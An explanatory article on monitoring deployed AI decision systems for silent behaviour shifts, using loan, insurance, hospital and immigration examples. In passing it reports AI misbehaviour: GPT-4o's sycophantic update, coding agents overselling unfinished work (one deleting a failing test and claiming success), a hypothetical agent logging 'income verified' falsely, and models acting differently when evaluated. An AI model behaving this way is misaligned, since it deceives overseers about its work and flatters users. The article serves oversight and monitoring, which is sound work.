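# Detecting AI incidents from changes in decision behaviour: approval rates, refusals, evidence use and tool calls

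## Decisions, logs and silent shifts

Behavioural monitoring of a deployed AI system means keeping count of what the system decides, as well as checking that it runs. Engineers have long checked that systems run by watching response times, memory and error messages, and they get a call when a server goes down. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this operational monitoring and distinguishes it from functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still does what its owners meant it to do.

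A silent shift is a change in how a system decides that raises no error and that nobody announced or noticed. For example, a lender's software can start approving people it would have turned down a month earlier, while its servers still respond promptly and without errors. Some silent shifts are harmless and a few are improvements, so operators need to distinguish an alarm, which is a signal leaving its expected range, from an incident, which is a confirmed failure that harmed or could harm someone.

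### What each kind of system records

A scoring model takes a fixed set of fields about a case, such as income, debts and years at an address, and computes a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A rule then compares the number with a cut-off. A lender with a 5% cut-off approves an applicant whose predicted risk is 4% and rejects one at 6%. Insurers can also score claims for fraud, and hospitals can score patients for the risk of getting worse and use a cut-off to decide when to send an alert.

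The decision boundary separates the cases a system approves from those it does not. In a scoring model, this is a cut-off score that anyone with access can read from a settings file. The log can be short, recording only the input fields, score, cut-off, model version, decision and time. An analyst can then recompute any past decision, provided the lender stored the field values the model received, since those in the customer database may have changed.

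A language-model assistant has no such number. It receives a request in ordinary words and either answers or declines. The boundary between the two is implicit and depends on the model's training, the operator's standing instructions for every conversation (the system prompt) and often separate filters. An operator can find that boundary only by looking at many requests and responses.

The log may not allow that. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* call for the names of the model requested and the model that answered, the reason the model stopped writing, and the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out. They make recording prompts, answers and system prompts opt-in, and warn that these may contain sensitive information. An operator who doesn't record them can count requests and tokens, but will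 struggle to tell a polite refusal from an answer.

An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use outside programs before it decides. A tool call is a request to one of these programs, such as a database query, a file read or a payment. A trace is the stored record of one task, from the first input to the final decision. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls this a trajectory and lists what each step contains: the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what came back. In a refund example from *Agent System Operations* (2026), the trace holds the customer's request, the output of an agent that handles policy, a second agent's call to an outside service, and the result of a final verification.

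Huo and colleagues argue that many failures are visible only in the trace, because an early mistake may have no visible effect until many steps later. But traces vary in how much detail they contain. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, recording a tool call's arguments and result is opt-in, and an error field appears only if the call ended in an error. So if results aren't recorded, a tool that returns nothing without raising an error can leave the same log entry as a tool that works.

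Operators usually learn whether a decision was right only later, if at all. The correct answer for a case, once known, is called its label. For a loan, the label is whether the borrower repaid, which can take months or years to learn. This delay is one reason an accuracy score can stay flat while decisions change. In the meantime, the operator can compare the system's behaviour with a baseline, the range of values a signal took while the operator believed the system was working properly. It often helps to keep a separate baseline for each segment, a subgroup of cases such as one product or region, because a rise in approvals for car loans can cancel out a fall for mortgages in the total. None of this is settled practice, and Rao and colleagues, who drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts, list how to set baselines and thresholds among the gaps in the field.

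### How a boundary moves without an error

The simplest cause of a shift in decisions is a changed cut-off. For example, a manager might lower it for a promotion and forget to restore it. Changed defaults are harder to spot. Suppose a software upgrade starts filling blank income fields with the average income, where the old version left them blank and sent those cases to a person. The scoring model hasn't changed and every program runs as coded, so no errors are logged.

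Companies that rent a language model from a provider have less control. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts a provider's possible changes by layer. The provider can change the model by training it further or compressing it. Around the model, it can alter the system prompt, safety filters, document retrieval, tool access, request routing and the amount of computing each answer gets. At the surface, it can replace one model with another mid-session.

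The name a customer sees may stay the same when the model behind it changes. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 for several successive model versions. Its changelog recorded at least one of those upgrades, but a customer's own log would not have shown the change if it stored only the requested name.

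An organisation's own edits can have the same effect. For example, staff might reword a prompt to shorten the answers, and the new wording might also make the model more likely to approve. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists prompt templates, retrieval pipelines and document collections, alongside new model versions, as things that can alter behaviour with no visible change to the product's own code. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a slower cause, in which prompts grow longer over time until output quality falls. It also concludes that error-rate alerts will not detect this class of failure, so operators have to monitor the distribution of outputs.

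Documents go out of date as well. Many assistants and agents look up passages in an index of documents before they answer, and if nobody updates the index, they keep retrieving outdated text. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official answer had reversed. When given the outdated text, a Llama model reversed its answer in 30% of the cases it had got right without any document, and a Qwen model did so in 37%. A system with a stale index can therefore do worse than one with no index, and its log would show a successful lookup each time.

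Tools can also fail silently. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) separates signalled failures, such as a timeout, from unsignalled ones, in which the tool reports success but returns empty, cut-off or corrupted content. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in a commercial people-search service. A search for the seniority level "vp" in companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people. The same search with "vice_president" returned none, and the service reported success both times. An agent cannot tell from the second result whether no such people exist or the service failed to interpret the query.

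### Changed cases, changed answers, changed system

The remaining cause is a different mix of cases, and it needs some notation, because a shift in the numbers can come from the world as well as from the software. Let *x* stand for everything the system receives about a case and *y* for the right answer. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, split the joint probability of the two into factors:

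P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The first factor describes which cases come in, and a change in it is called data drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions from its customers' social and economic circumstances while its customer base slowly changes. Similarly, a lender that starts to advertise to students will see lower incomes and shorter credit histories from applicants, even if a student with a given income and history is as likely to repay as before.

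The second factor links a case to its right answer, and a change in it is called concept drift. If interest rates rise, for example, people who could have repaid a loan last year may now default on it, although their applications look identical. Lu and colleagues use the term for a change in either factor, while *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, uses it only for the second. The narrower sense suits an operator better because the two changes call for different remedies. Lu and colleagues also call a change in the second factor "decision boundary drift", but they mean the boundary a perfect decision-maker would draw, so the system's own boundary may not have moved.

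Either kind can happen suddenly, as with a new tax rule. It can also happen incrementally, through a series of intermediate states, or gradually, with the old and new patterns alternating for a while. Some patterns recur, as holiday borrowing does every winter.

Neither factor describes the system. Write *g* for the whole path from a case to an outcome, including the model, the prompt, the cut-off, the documents and the tools. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language-model systems safely, measures a change in *g* between one version and the next as the probability that the two give different outcomes for the same request:

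D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

A value above zero does not prove failure, because the new outcomes may be better. Some disagreement is also normal with a language model, since the same version can decide the same case differently on two runs. The measure does not detect changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

The approval rate is the share of cases the system decides in the applicant's favour over a stated period. It equals Pr[g(x) = approve], with *x* drawn from P(x), so it can change only if the incoming cases or the system change. It does not depend on the right answer *y*. Pure concept drift therefore leaves the approval rate unchanged, and the lender keeps approving the same kinds of applicants at the same rate while more of them default. The lender cannot detect this failure from counts of decisions and has to wait for labels or outside news. Conversely,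 a jump in approvals may mean only that better applicants have applied. Distinguishing these situations in practice requires replays and comparisons, which a daily count cannot provide.

### The loan agent

In an invented example, a lender's loan agent decides 400 applications a day. For each one, it reads the form, fetches a credit report, calls a tool to verify the applicant's income, consults the lending rules, and approves or declines. A typical case takes six tool calls. Huo and colleagues suggest that, in practice, an application with many documents might take hundreds of calls across several agents.

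One day the income tool starts returning empty results on many calls, with a success status and no error message. The agent tries again. When the retries also return nothing, it gives up and decides without the income check.

| Invented loan agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications decided per day | 400 | 400 |
| Median tool calls per case | 6 | 9 |
| Cases with income verified | 95% (380) | 72% (288) |
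| Approval rate | 62% (248) | 70% (280) |
| Servers and error counts | normal | normal |

Each day, 92 more people than before get a decision without an income check, and the agent approves 32 more loans. If those 92 are typical applicants and nothing else has changed, about 57 of them would have got a loan anyway. Adding the 32 extra approvals makes 89 out of 92, so the agent is in effect treating a missing check as a passed one. The median number of calls per case can rise to nine only if about half the cases now take at least nine calls. That is many more than the 28% that end up unverified, so the retries must often be succeeding.

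Silent tool failures are well documented, and so are models' weak responses to them. Li and colleagues ran language models against live services that failed silently, and the models noticed the failure in 12% of cases and repaired none. Several of the researchers work for Monid, whose platform carried the calls, though they released the records of each call for others to check. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the real gap in awareness is wider than it appears from the first two figures.

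The example generously assumes that the agent retries. After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in at most 22.2% of trials. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces invented answers to agents that accept bad data on first contact, before any retry. Such an agent would have left the lender's median at six.

Each signal would show the lender something different. A change in the approval rate shows that the approval threshold has moved relative to the incoming cases, but not why. Evidence use, meaning how far a decision consults and depends on the records and checks it is supposed to rest on, comes closest to identifying the fault, since the fall in verified cases points to the income tool. A change in tool calls per task shows that the agent is doing more work than usual or skipping some. *AgentAssay* (2026) argues that an agent's pattern of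 tool use varies little from run to run even though its wording changes, which would make a departure easier to spot. The refusal rate, the share of requests a language model declines to carry out in whole or in part, would probably stay flat at this lender, because an agent that denies a loan has still completed its task.

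## Why accuracy scores miss these failures

An accuracy score is the share of a system's decisions that match the right answer. It could stay steady throughout the income tool's failure, even though it is the obvious way for a lender to check whether its loan agent still works. The lender needs labels to compute the score, and it gets them late and only for some applicants. The score also counts different kinds of error as the same, and engineers often measure it on a stored test set that leaves out much of the live system.

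### Labels arrive late

The wait for a label depends on the business. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives 12 to 36 months for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud, while reports of suspected money laundering can take years to resolve. A companion paper, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), gives months to years for insurance claims and calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period.

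Part of the wait comes from how the label is defined. A credit score typically predicts whether a borrower will fall seriously behind within a fixed period, so nobody can record a success until that period ends. The Federal Reserve told Congress in a report that the developers of VantageScore, a US credit score, used 24 months, while its own study used 18. Defaults can show up much sooner, so the first labels to arrive are mostly defaults. A lender can still learn from them by comparing missed payments on three-month-old loans with those on earlier loans at the same age.

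An accuracy score computed today therefore describes decisions made a year or more ago. In the loan example, the agent approves 32 extra loans a day. The shortest wait for credit outcomes that Solozobov gives is 12 months, and in that time the agent would approve 11,680 extra loans. Throughout that year, the lender's accuracy score would cover only loans from before the tool broke.

Some operators try to fill the gap by estimating accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a model gives each of 100 approved applicants a 4% risk of default, about four of those approvals should turn out to be mistakes, so the estimated accuracy is 96%. This works only while the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 4% of such borrowers default. As Solozobov points out, concept drift breaks the calibration, and the estimate is then usually too high. In a recession, ten of the same 100 borrowers might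 default while the estimate stayed at 96%.

### Refused applicants never get a label

Waiting helps only with the applicants a lender approves, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name and used the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared an algorithm's bail decisions with those of judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017).

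Hospitals have a similar problem, because doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test. Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias", and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces work on it to 1983.

The share of cases with no known outcome can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Only 53,367 of them, or 14%, became loans with a known outcome. LendingClub issued no loans to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, so an analyst has no similar borrowers from whom to estimate whether they would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research that found that testing a credit model on approved applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

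How much this matters depends on whether a change makes the system stricter or more lenient. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate its small loans. When the AI system would have refused a borrower whom the loan officers had approved, the repayment records showed whether that borrower defaulted. There were no such records for applicants the system would have approved but the officers had refused, because they never received a loan.

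If a live lending system becomes more lenient, the extra loans eventually produce repayment labels, but if it becomes stricter, the people it wrongly refuses drop out of the data. Suppose a lender approves 620 of every 1,000 applicants, 575 of whom will repay, and its system then starts refusing 100 of those good applicants along with 10 of the bad ones. The repayment rate among approved borrowers rises slightly, from 92.7% to 93.1%, so the system appears to have improved even though it now turns away 100 more people who would have repaid. The approval rate, which can be measured without labels, falls from 62% to 51%.

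Statisticians have several partial remedies. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed one called contraction, which requires some decision-makers to be more lenient than others. An analyst takes the cases of the most lenient judge, who has produced the most labels, and has the model refuse more of them until its approval rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares how often the two sets of approvals went wrong. A lender with a single automated system has no such range of decision-makers.

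Lenders also use reject inference, which estimates the missing outcomes of refused applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 of them default. It also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that, when a lender repeatedly retrains its model, such methods can raise accuracy while recall, the share of actual defaulters that the model catches, collapses. An accuracy score based partly on estimated outcomes can therefore rise while the model gets worse at identifying defaulters.

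A more cautious approach is to work out how large the uncertainty is. D’Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing a live system with a proposed one that has only been run on old cases. The range of possible differences in the cost of errors has this width:

width = (1 + ℓ) × Pr(live system refuses, proposed system approves)

Here ℓ is the cost of refusing a good applicant relative to the cost of approving a bad one. Suppose both errors cost the same, so ℓ = 1, and that out of 1,000 applicants, the proposed system would approve 80 whom the live system refused. If all 80 would have repaid, the proposed system makes 80 fewer errors on them, and if all would have defaulted, it makes 80 more. The difference in accuracy between the systems could therefore lie anywhere in a range 16 percentage points wide.

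A randomised trial of two live systems does better because it lets the lender compare the number of wrong refusals without knowing which refusals were wrong. Random assignment gives both groups about the same share of creditworthy applicants, so if one group has 40 more repaid loans, it must also have about 40 fewer wrong refusals.

### Opposite errors cancel

Accuracy can hide a large change even when the right answer is known for every case, as in a test file where experts have judged every application. Suppose such a file covers 1,000 applicants to the invented lender, or two and a half days' worth, and 620 of them are creditworthy.

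| Outcome per 1,000 applicants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants approved | 575 | 615 |
| Bad applicants approved | 45 | 85 |
| Good applicants refused | 45 | 5 |
| Bad applicants refused | 335 | 295 |
| Approval rate | 62% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 91% |

The system makes 90 mistakes both times. Before the change, half of them were bad loans and half were wrong refusals. Afterwards, 85 of the 90 are bad loans. Write *G* for the number of good applicants, *B* for bad applicants approved, *R* for good applicants refused and *N* for the total:

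accuracy = 1 − (B + R) / N

approval rate = (G + B − R) / N

Accuracy depends on the sum of the two error counts, and the approval rate depends on the difference between them. When one count rises and the other falls by the same amount, the sum stays at 90 while the difference goes from 0 to 80, so only the approval rate changes. The approval rate misses errors that increase equally. If both counts rose from 45 to 85, the approval rate would stay at 62% while accuracy fell to 83%.

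The trade matters because the two errors rarely cost the same. If a bad loan loses the lender $5,000 and a wrong refusal loses it $500 in profit, the total cost rises from $247,500 to $427,500. In practice, the lender wouldn't know which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, but it would eventually see the default rate among its borrowers climb from 7.3% to 12.1%. The default rate shows the change because it excludes wrong refusals, and the drop in those offset the extra bad loans in the accuracy score.

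A change in the mix of cases can also raise accuracy without any improvement in the model. *CredWise* (2026) tested a credit-risk model on loans from two successive years. Accuracy rose from 64.0% in 2017 to 65.4% in 2018, while precision, the share of flagged loans that defaulted, fell from 35.4% to 26.0%. Together with the recall figures, these results imply that defaults fell from about 23% of the loans to 16%, so the model had more good loans to get right. Even a model that predicted repayment for every borrower the German bank accepted would be 95.8% accurate, though it would catch no defaults.

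### AUC ignores the cut-off

Analysts who know these weaknesses often instead use AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which measures how well a model's scores rank cases. For a credit model, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaults has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen one who repays. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The definition of AUC contains no cut-off, so changing the cut-off cannot change the AUC. Suppose two good applicants have predicted risks of 2% and 6%, and two bad ones have 4% and 9%. In three of the four possible pairs of a good and a bad applicant, the bad one has the higher predicted risk, so the AUC is 0.75. With a cut-off of 5%, the lender approves one good applicant and one bad one. If the cut-off rises to 10%, the lender approves all four, and the AUC is still 0.75.

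The same happens if the cut-off stays fixed and the scores move together. An upgrade that halved every predicted risk would leave the ranking intact but put all four applicants below 5%. A looser cut-off could also produce the change in the table above, since it lets in more good and more bad applicants. AUC still measures whether the model can separate good applicants from bad ones, but it doesn't reflect where the lender sets the cut-off, and it doesn't apply to an agent that approves or declines without giving a score.

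### Test sets leave out the live system

A team can avoid waiting for labels by regularly running the system on a fixed set of cases with known answers. But the result describes the system only under test conditions. For example, engineers at the lender might store an income record with each test application so that results are comparable between runs. The agent would then find every record it needed in the test, and its score would not change when the live income tool began to return nothing.

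Rao and colleagues point out that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the range of real use. They also note that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, and so may behave differently in a test. A team can partly close this gap by sending a probe set, a fixed list of inputs, through the live system.

Anthropic's September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes a failure of this kind, in which three faults degraded answers from its Claude models during August and early September. From August 5, Anthropic's systems sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, about 0.8% at first, to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of the model's requests. A second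 fault, from August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a bug in the compiler that translates code for the chips, sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and tries them on a small group of users first. These checks did not detect the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic gives noisy evaluations as one reason. A fault in 0.8% of requests can lower a success rate by at most 0.8 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.3 points on a test of 1,000 questions with a true score of 80%. The compiler bug was even harder to catch because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

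An average over requests also understated how many people the routing fault affected. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages were then likely to go there too.

User complaints eventually revealed the faults. In early August, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month, after they became more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with the traffic change it had made that day. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.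 It published another postmortem in April 2026.

OpenAI's failure earlier that year had a different cause, since its tests did not measure the behaviour that went wrong. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results on its stored tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead.

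The user trial was also weaker evidence than it may have seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial used the same ratings to measure success. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the trial. After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

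### Recovered mistakes and false reports of success

Anthropic also said its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that marks only the final answer gives full credit to an agent that made two mistakes and corrected them. Many of the loan agent's retries also succeed, and the decisions in those cases are as good as before. Accuracy therefore falls only when retries fail, even though the agent is already working around a fault that may get worse.

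An agent can also fail and report that it succeeded. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined how often this happens in 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from a public collection called SWE-chat, and the rest came from the staff and systems of Transluce, the AI research organisation behind the study. The study defined overselling as making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work, such as declaring an unfinished task done. A language model read each session and applied written rules to decide whether the agent had oversold its work and whether the case was severe. A severe case was either blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as a destructive action that is hard to undo.

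The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions (about 86) and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions (about four). These figures exclude milder cases. The difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on who uses the agents and for what, so neither figure may apply to another operator's system. The study also reports results by model, but Zhang warns against comparing them because each model handled a different, non-random set of tasks.

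In one session, the agent had to convert a set of software tests to a new format. It couldn't get one test to work, so it deleted that test and then reported that it had converted the tests. If a team measures success by the share of tests that pass, deleting a failing test raises the score. The loan agent could similarly write "income verified" in a case file after the tool had returned nothing. A dashboard that counted those notes would show no fall in verified cases, so the lender needs to count the tool's results instead.

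### What only labels and review can settle

Accuracy scores are still needed, because counts of behaviour cannot detect pure concept drift. Solozobov confirmed this by altering data on 1.37 million LendingClub loans. Four monitors tracked the borrowers' features, the scores and two measures of the model's confidence. They reacted when the features changed, but under pure concept drift they did not change at all in any period.

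When a count shows that decisions changed, the lender still needs labels or a human review to learn whether they got worse. Its approval rate would rise from 62% to 70% whether or not the 80 extra borrowers per 1,000 went on to repay.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators revised in April 2026, also includes outcomes analysis in model validation. Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what then happened. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it covers a lender's scoring model but not its loan agent.

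Reviewing the agent's decisions can partly make up for the missing labels. In the example, about 89 people a day get a loan without an income check. Staff could take a random sample of those files, ask the applicants for payslips and decide the cases again. Within days they could estimate how many of the loans broke the lender's own rules, though they would not learn who will repay.

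## Approval, denial and alert rates

An operator can compute an approval rate on the day the system makes its decisions, without waiting for labels. Insurers often report the denial rate instead, and hospitals can track an alert rate, the share of patients a model flags for attention.

### How the rate moves

With many credit scores, a higher number means a safer borrower. For a model of this kind, the approval rate over a period is the share of scores at or above the cut-off:

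approval rate = (cases with score ≥ cut-off) / (all cases scored)

If the score is instead a predicted risk of default, the lender approves the cases below the cut-off. For a hospital model that warns of high risk, the formula gives the alert rate.

Suppose ten applicants score 480, 540, 580, 610, 640, 660, 690, 720, 750 and 790. With a cut-off of 620, the lender approves six, or 60%. If a manager lowers the cut-off to 600, the applicant with 610 is also approved and the rate rises to 70%. If a software upgrade instead adds 15 points to every score, that applicant has 625 and the rate is again 70%. The rate would also be 70% if the system didn't change but an applicant with 700 replaced the one with 540. The lender can confirm a lowered cut-off from the log, but an analyst has to rerun old cases to find out whether higher scores came from the upgrade or the applicants.

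The change in the approval rate depends on how many cases lie near the cut-off. If 3% of applicants score between 610 and 619, lowering the cut-off from 620 to 610 adds three percentage points. A bug that scrambled scores above 700 would not change the approval rate if those scores all stayed above 620, but a lender that sets interest rates by score would charge many of those applicants the wrong interest rate.

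### What to count

The choice of denominator can change the approval rate as much as a real fault does. The loan agent receives 400 applications a day, approves 248 and declines 152. Suppose a new rule makes it refer to staff 40 of the applications it would have declined. It still approves 248 people but now decides only 360 cases, so its approval rate as a share of decided cases rises from 62% to 69%. The broken income tool caused almost the same rise, to 70%, but there the agent was approving 32 more people a day.

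The lender can avoid the confusion by reporting each outcome as a share of all the applications it received on a given day. Approvals then stay at 62%, refusals fall from 38% to 28%, and the other 10% appear as escalations. Withdrawals need their own share because a slow review may lead applicants to give up. Undecided cases need one too, because an agent that approves easy cases at once and takes weeks over hard ones will show a higher approval rate for yesterday's decided applications than for last month's.

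Some models also abstain. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe a hospital model that looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and marks unfamiliar cases as indeterminate. A rise in indeterminate cases can reduce the number of alerts, and a hospital that counted only alerts could mistake this for healthier patients.

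Another difficulty is that hospital models score the same patient many times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 13.6% of one model's predictions reached the alert threshold in the first two hours of a stay, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. So if patients start staying longer, the share of predictions that trigger an alert will tend to fall, even if just as many patients trigger one.

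Most of these choices arise in WISeR, a pilot that Medicare, the US federal health insurer for people aged 65 and over, began in January 2026. The pilot introduces prior authorisation, meaning the insurer's approval before a treatment, for selected services in six states. A private company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, allows a company to affirm a request, affirm part of it (since April 6), refuse it or dismiss it. Dismissals cover duplicates, requests outside the pilot and requests with missing details, and nobody reviews these for medical need. Including them in the denominator lowers the approval rate without any change in medical judgement.

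Doctors can also resubmit a refused request as often as they like. Suppose doctors request a treatment for 100 patients, and the company approves 60 requests at first and 30 of the other 40 after doctors resubmit them. The approval rate is 60% of first decisions, 64% of all decisions (90 of 140) or 90% of patients. Any of these rates can serve as a signal if the operator uses the same one consistently.

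Exemptions can lower the approval rate by removing requests from the count. According to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026), a notice from the contractor for Washington State, providers with an average approval rate of at least 80% were told on June 1 that they no longer needed to request approval. Suppose these providers had sent 300 of every 1,000 requests and had 270 approved, while the rest sent 700 and had 200 approved. Exempting them would lower the overall approval rate from 47% to 29%, even if the contractor treated the remaining requests exactly as before.

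### Segments that cancel out

An overall rate is a weighted average of its segments' rates, so it can stay steady while two segments move in opposite directions. Suppose the lender receives 300 car loan applications and 100 mortgage applications a day.

| Invented lender | Applications | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 300 | 192 (64%) | 210 (70%) |
| Mortgages | 100 | 56 (56%) | 38 (38%) |
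| Total | 400 | 248 (62%) | 248 (62%) |

The approval rate for mortgages falls by 18 percentage points and the rate for car loans rises by only six, but there are three times as many car loan applications, so the overall approval rate doesn't change. About a third of the mortgage applicants who would have got a loan no longer do.

A change in a small segment can be too small to notice in the overall rate, even when no other segment offsets it. If mortgages made up 1% of applications, the same 18-point fall would lower the overall rate by less than 0.2 points. Tracking each segment's rate separately solves this, but daily rates are noisier for small segments.

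Cases can be segmented by what the agent did, as well as by product or region. When the income tool failed, the lender could have split its cases by whether the agent had verified the applicant's income. If the affected applicants were typical, the approval rate would have stayed at 62% among the 288 verified cases and reached about 90% among the other 112. That difference is much larger than the rise from 62% to 70% in the overall approval rate.

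### The immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2013 to help decide whether to detain people facing deportation. It rates each person's flight risk and danger to the public. It could originally recommend detention without bond, detention with the option of release on bond, outright release, or referral to a supervisor. Officers could override its recommendations.

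*Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), a court filing, analyses 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York City office from January 2013 to September 2019. The tool recommended bond in 21% of cases until February 13, 2015, and never after that. It recommended release in 5% of cases until June 5, 2017. After that it recommended release only three times, all on a single day in 2019, and Hausman believes those are data errors.

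Ending release recommendations lowered the tool's overall release rate by only 5 percentage points, because the rate had been just 5%. The drop was much larger among people the tool rated low in both flight risk and danger, from 599 of 874 cases (69%) to none of 322. The officers' final decisions show the same contrast.

| Share detained without bond, New York | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
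| All cases | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| Low flight risk and low danger | 35% | 58% | 97% |

Between 2016 and 2018, the overall detention rate rose by about five points, while the rate for low-risk people rose by almost 40 points. Someone monitoring only the overall rate would have clearly seen the 2015 change but could easily have missed the 2017 one.

The cause in 2017 was a policy choice that ICE carried out through software. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it had removed the release recommendation to align the process with a presidential order on immigration enforcement (Defense One, 2018). The tool worked as its owners intended, so no check for malfunctions would have caught the change.

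The public learned of the edit about a year later, when Reuters reported it. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE for its records in July 2018, and Hausman's counts of those records reached the court in February 2020, more than two and a half years after the edit. The Intercept (2020) reported from the same data that the bond option had been removed in 2015.

The chance of release, including release on bond, also fell by about half after the edit, from around 10% to around 5%. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found this by comparing decisions made just before and just after the edit, when little else should have differed. He could not separate the effect of the missing recommendation from that of changes to the flight-risk scores.

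### Denials of care after hospital

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines the three largest insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. It concentrates on post-acute care, which patients receive in specialised facilities after a hospital stay. The largest change at UnitedHealthcare was in post-acute care.

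| UnitedHealthcare denial rates | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| All requests | 7.3% | | | 7.6% |

The post-acute denial rate rose by about 160%. The subcommittee gives the rise as 172%, which does not match its own rates. The rates and the number of requests imply roughly 22,000 denials in 2019 and 74,500 in 2022. Skilled nursing made up about 84% of the requests in 2019 and 83% in 2022, so a shift towards facilities with high denial rates cannot explain the increase. The overall denial rate, the only one the public could see, rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

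Part of the explanation is that post-acute care accounts for a small share of all requests. Another part is that the denial rate for home health care fell over the period, and UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many home health requests in 2022 as in 2021. The company said it had begun requiring approval for some home services that previously didn't need it, and also pointed to changes in Medicare's payment periods and in patients' preferences. A large number of new requests with a low denial rate would lower the overall denial rate even if denial rates rose for every type of facility.

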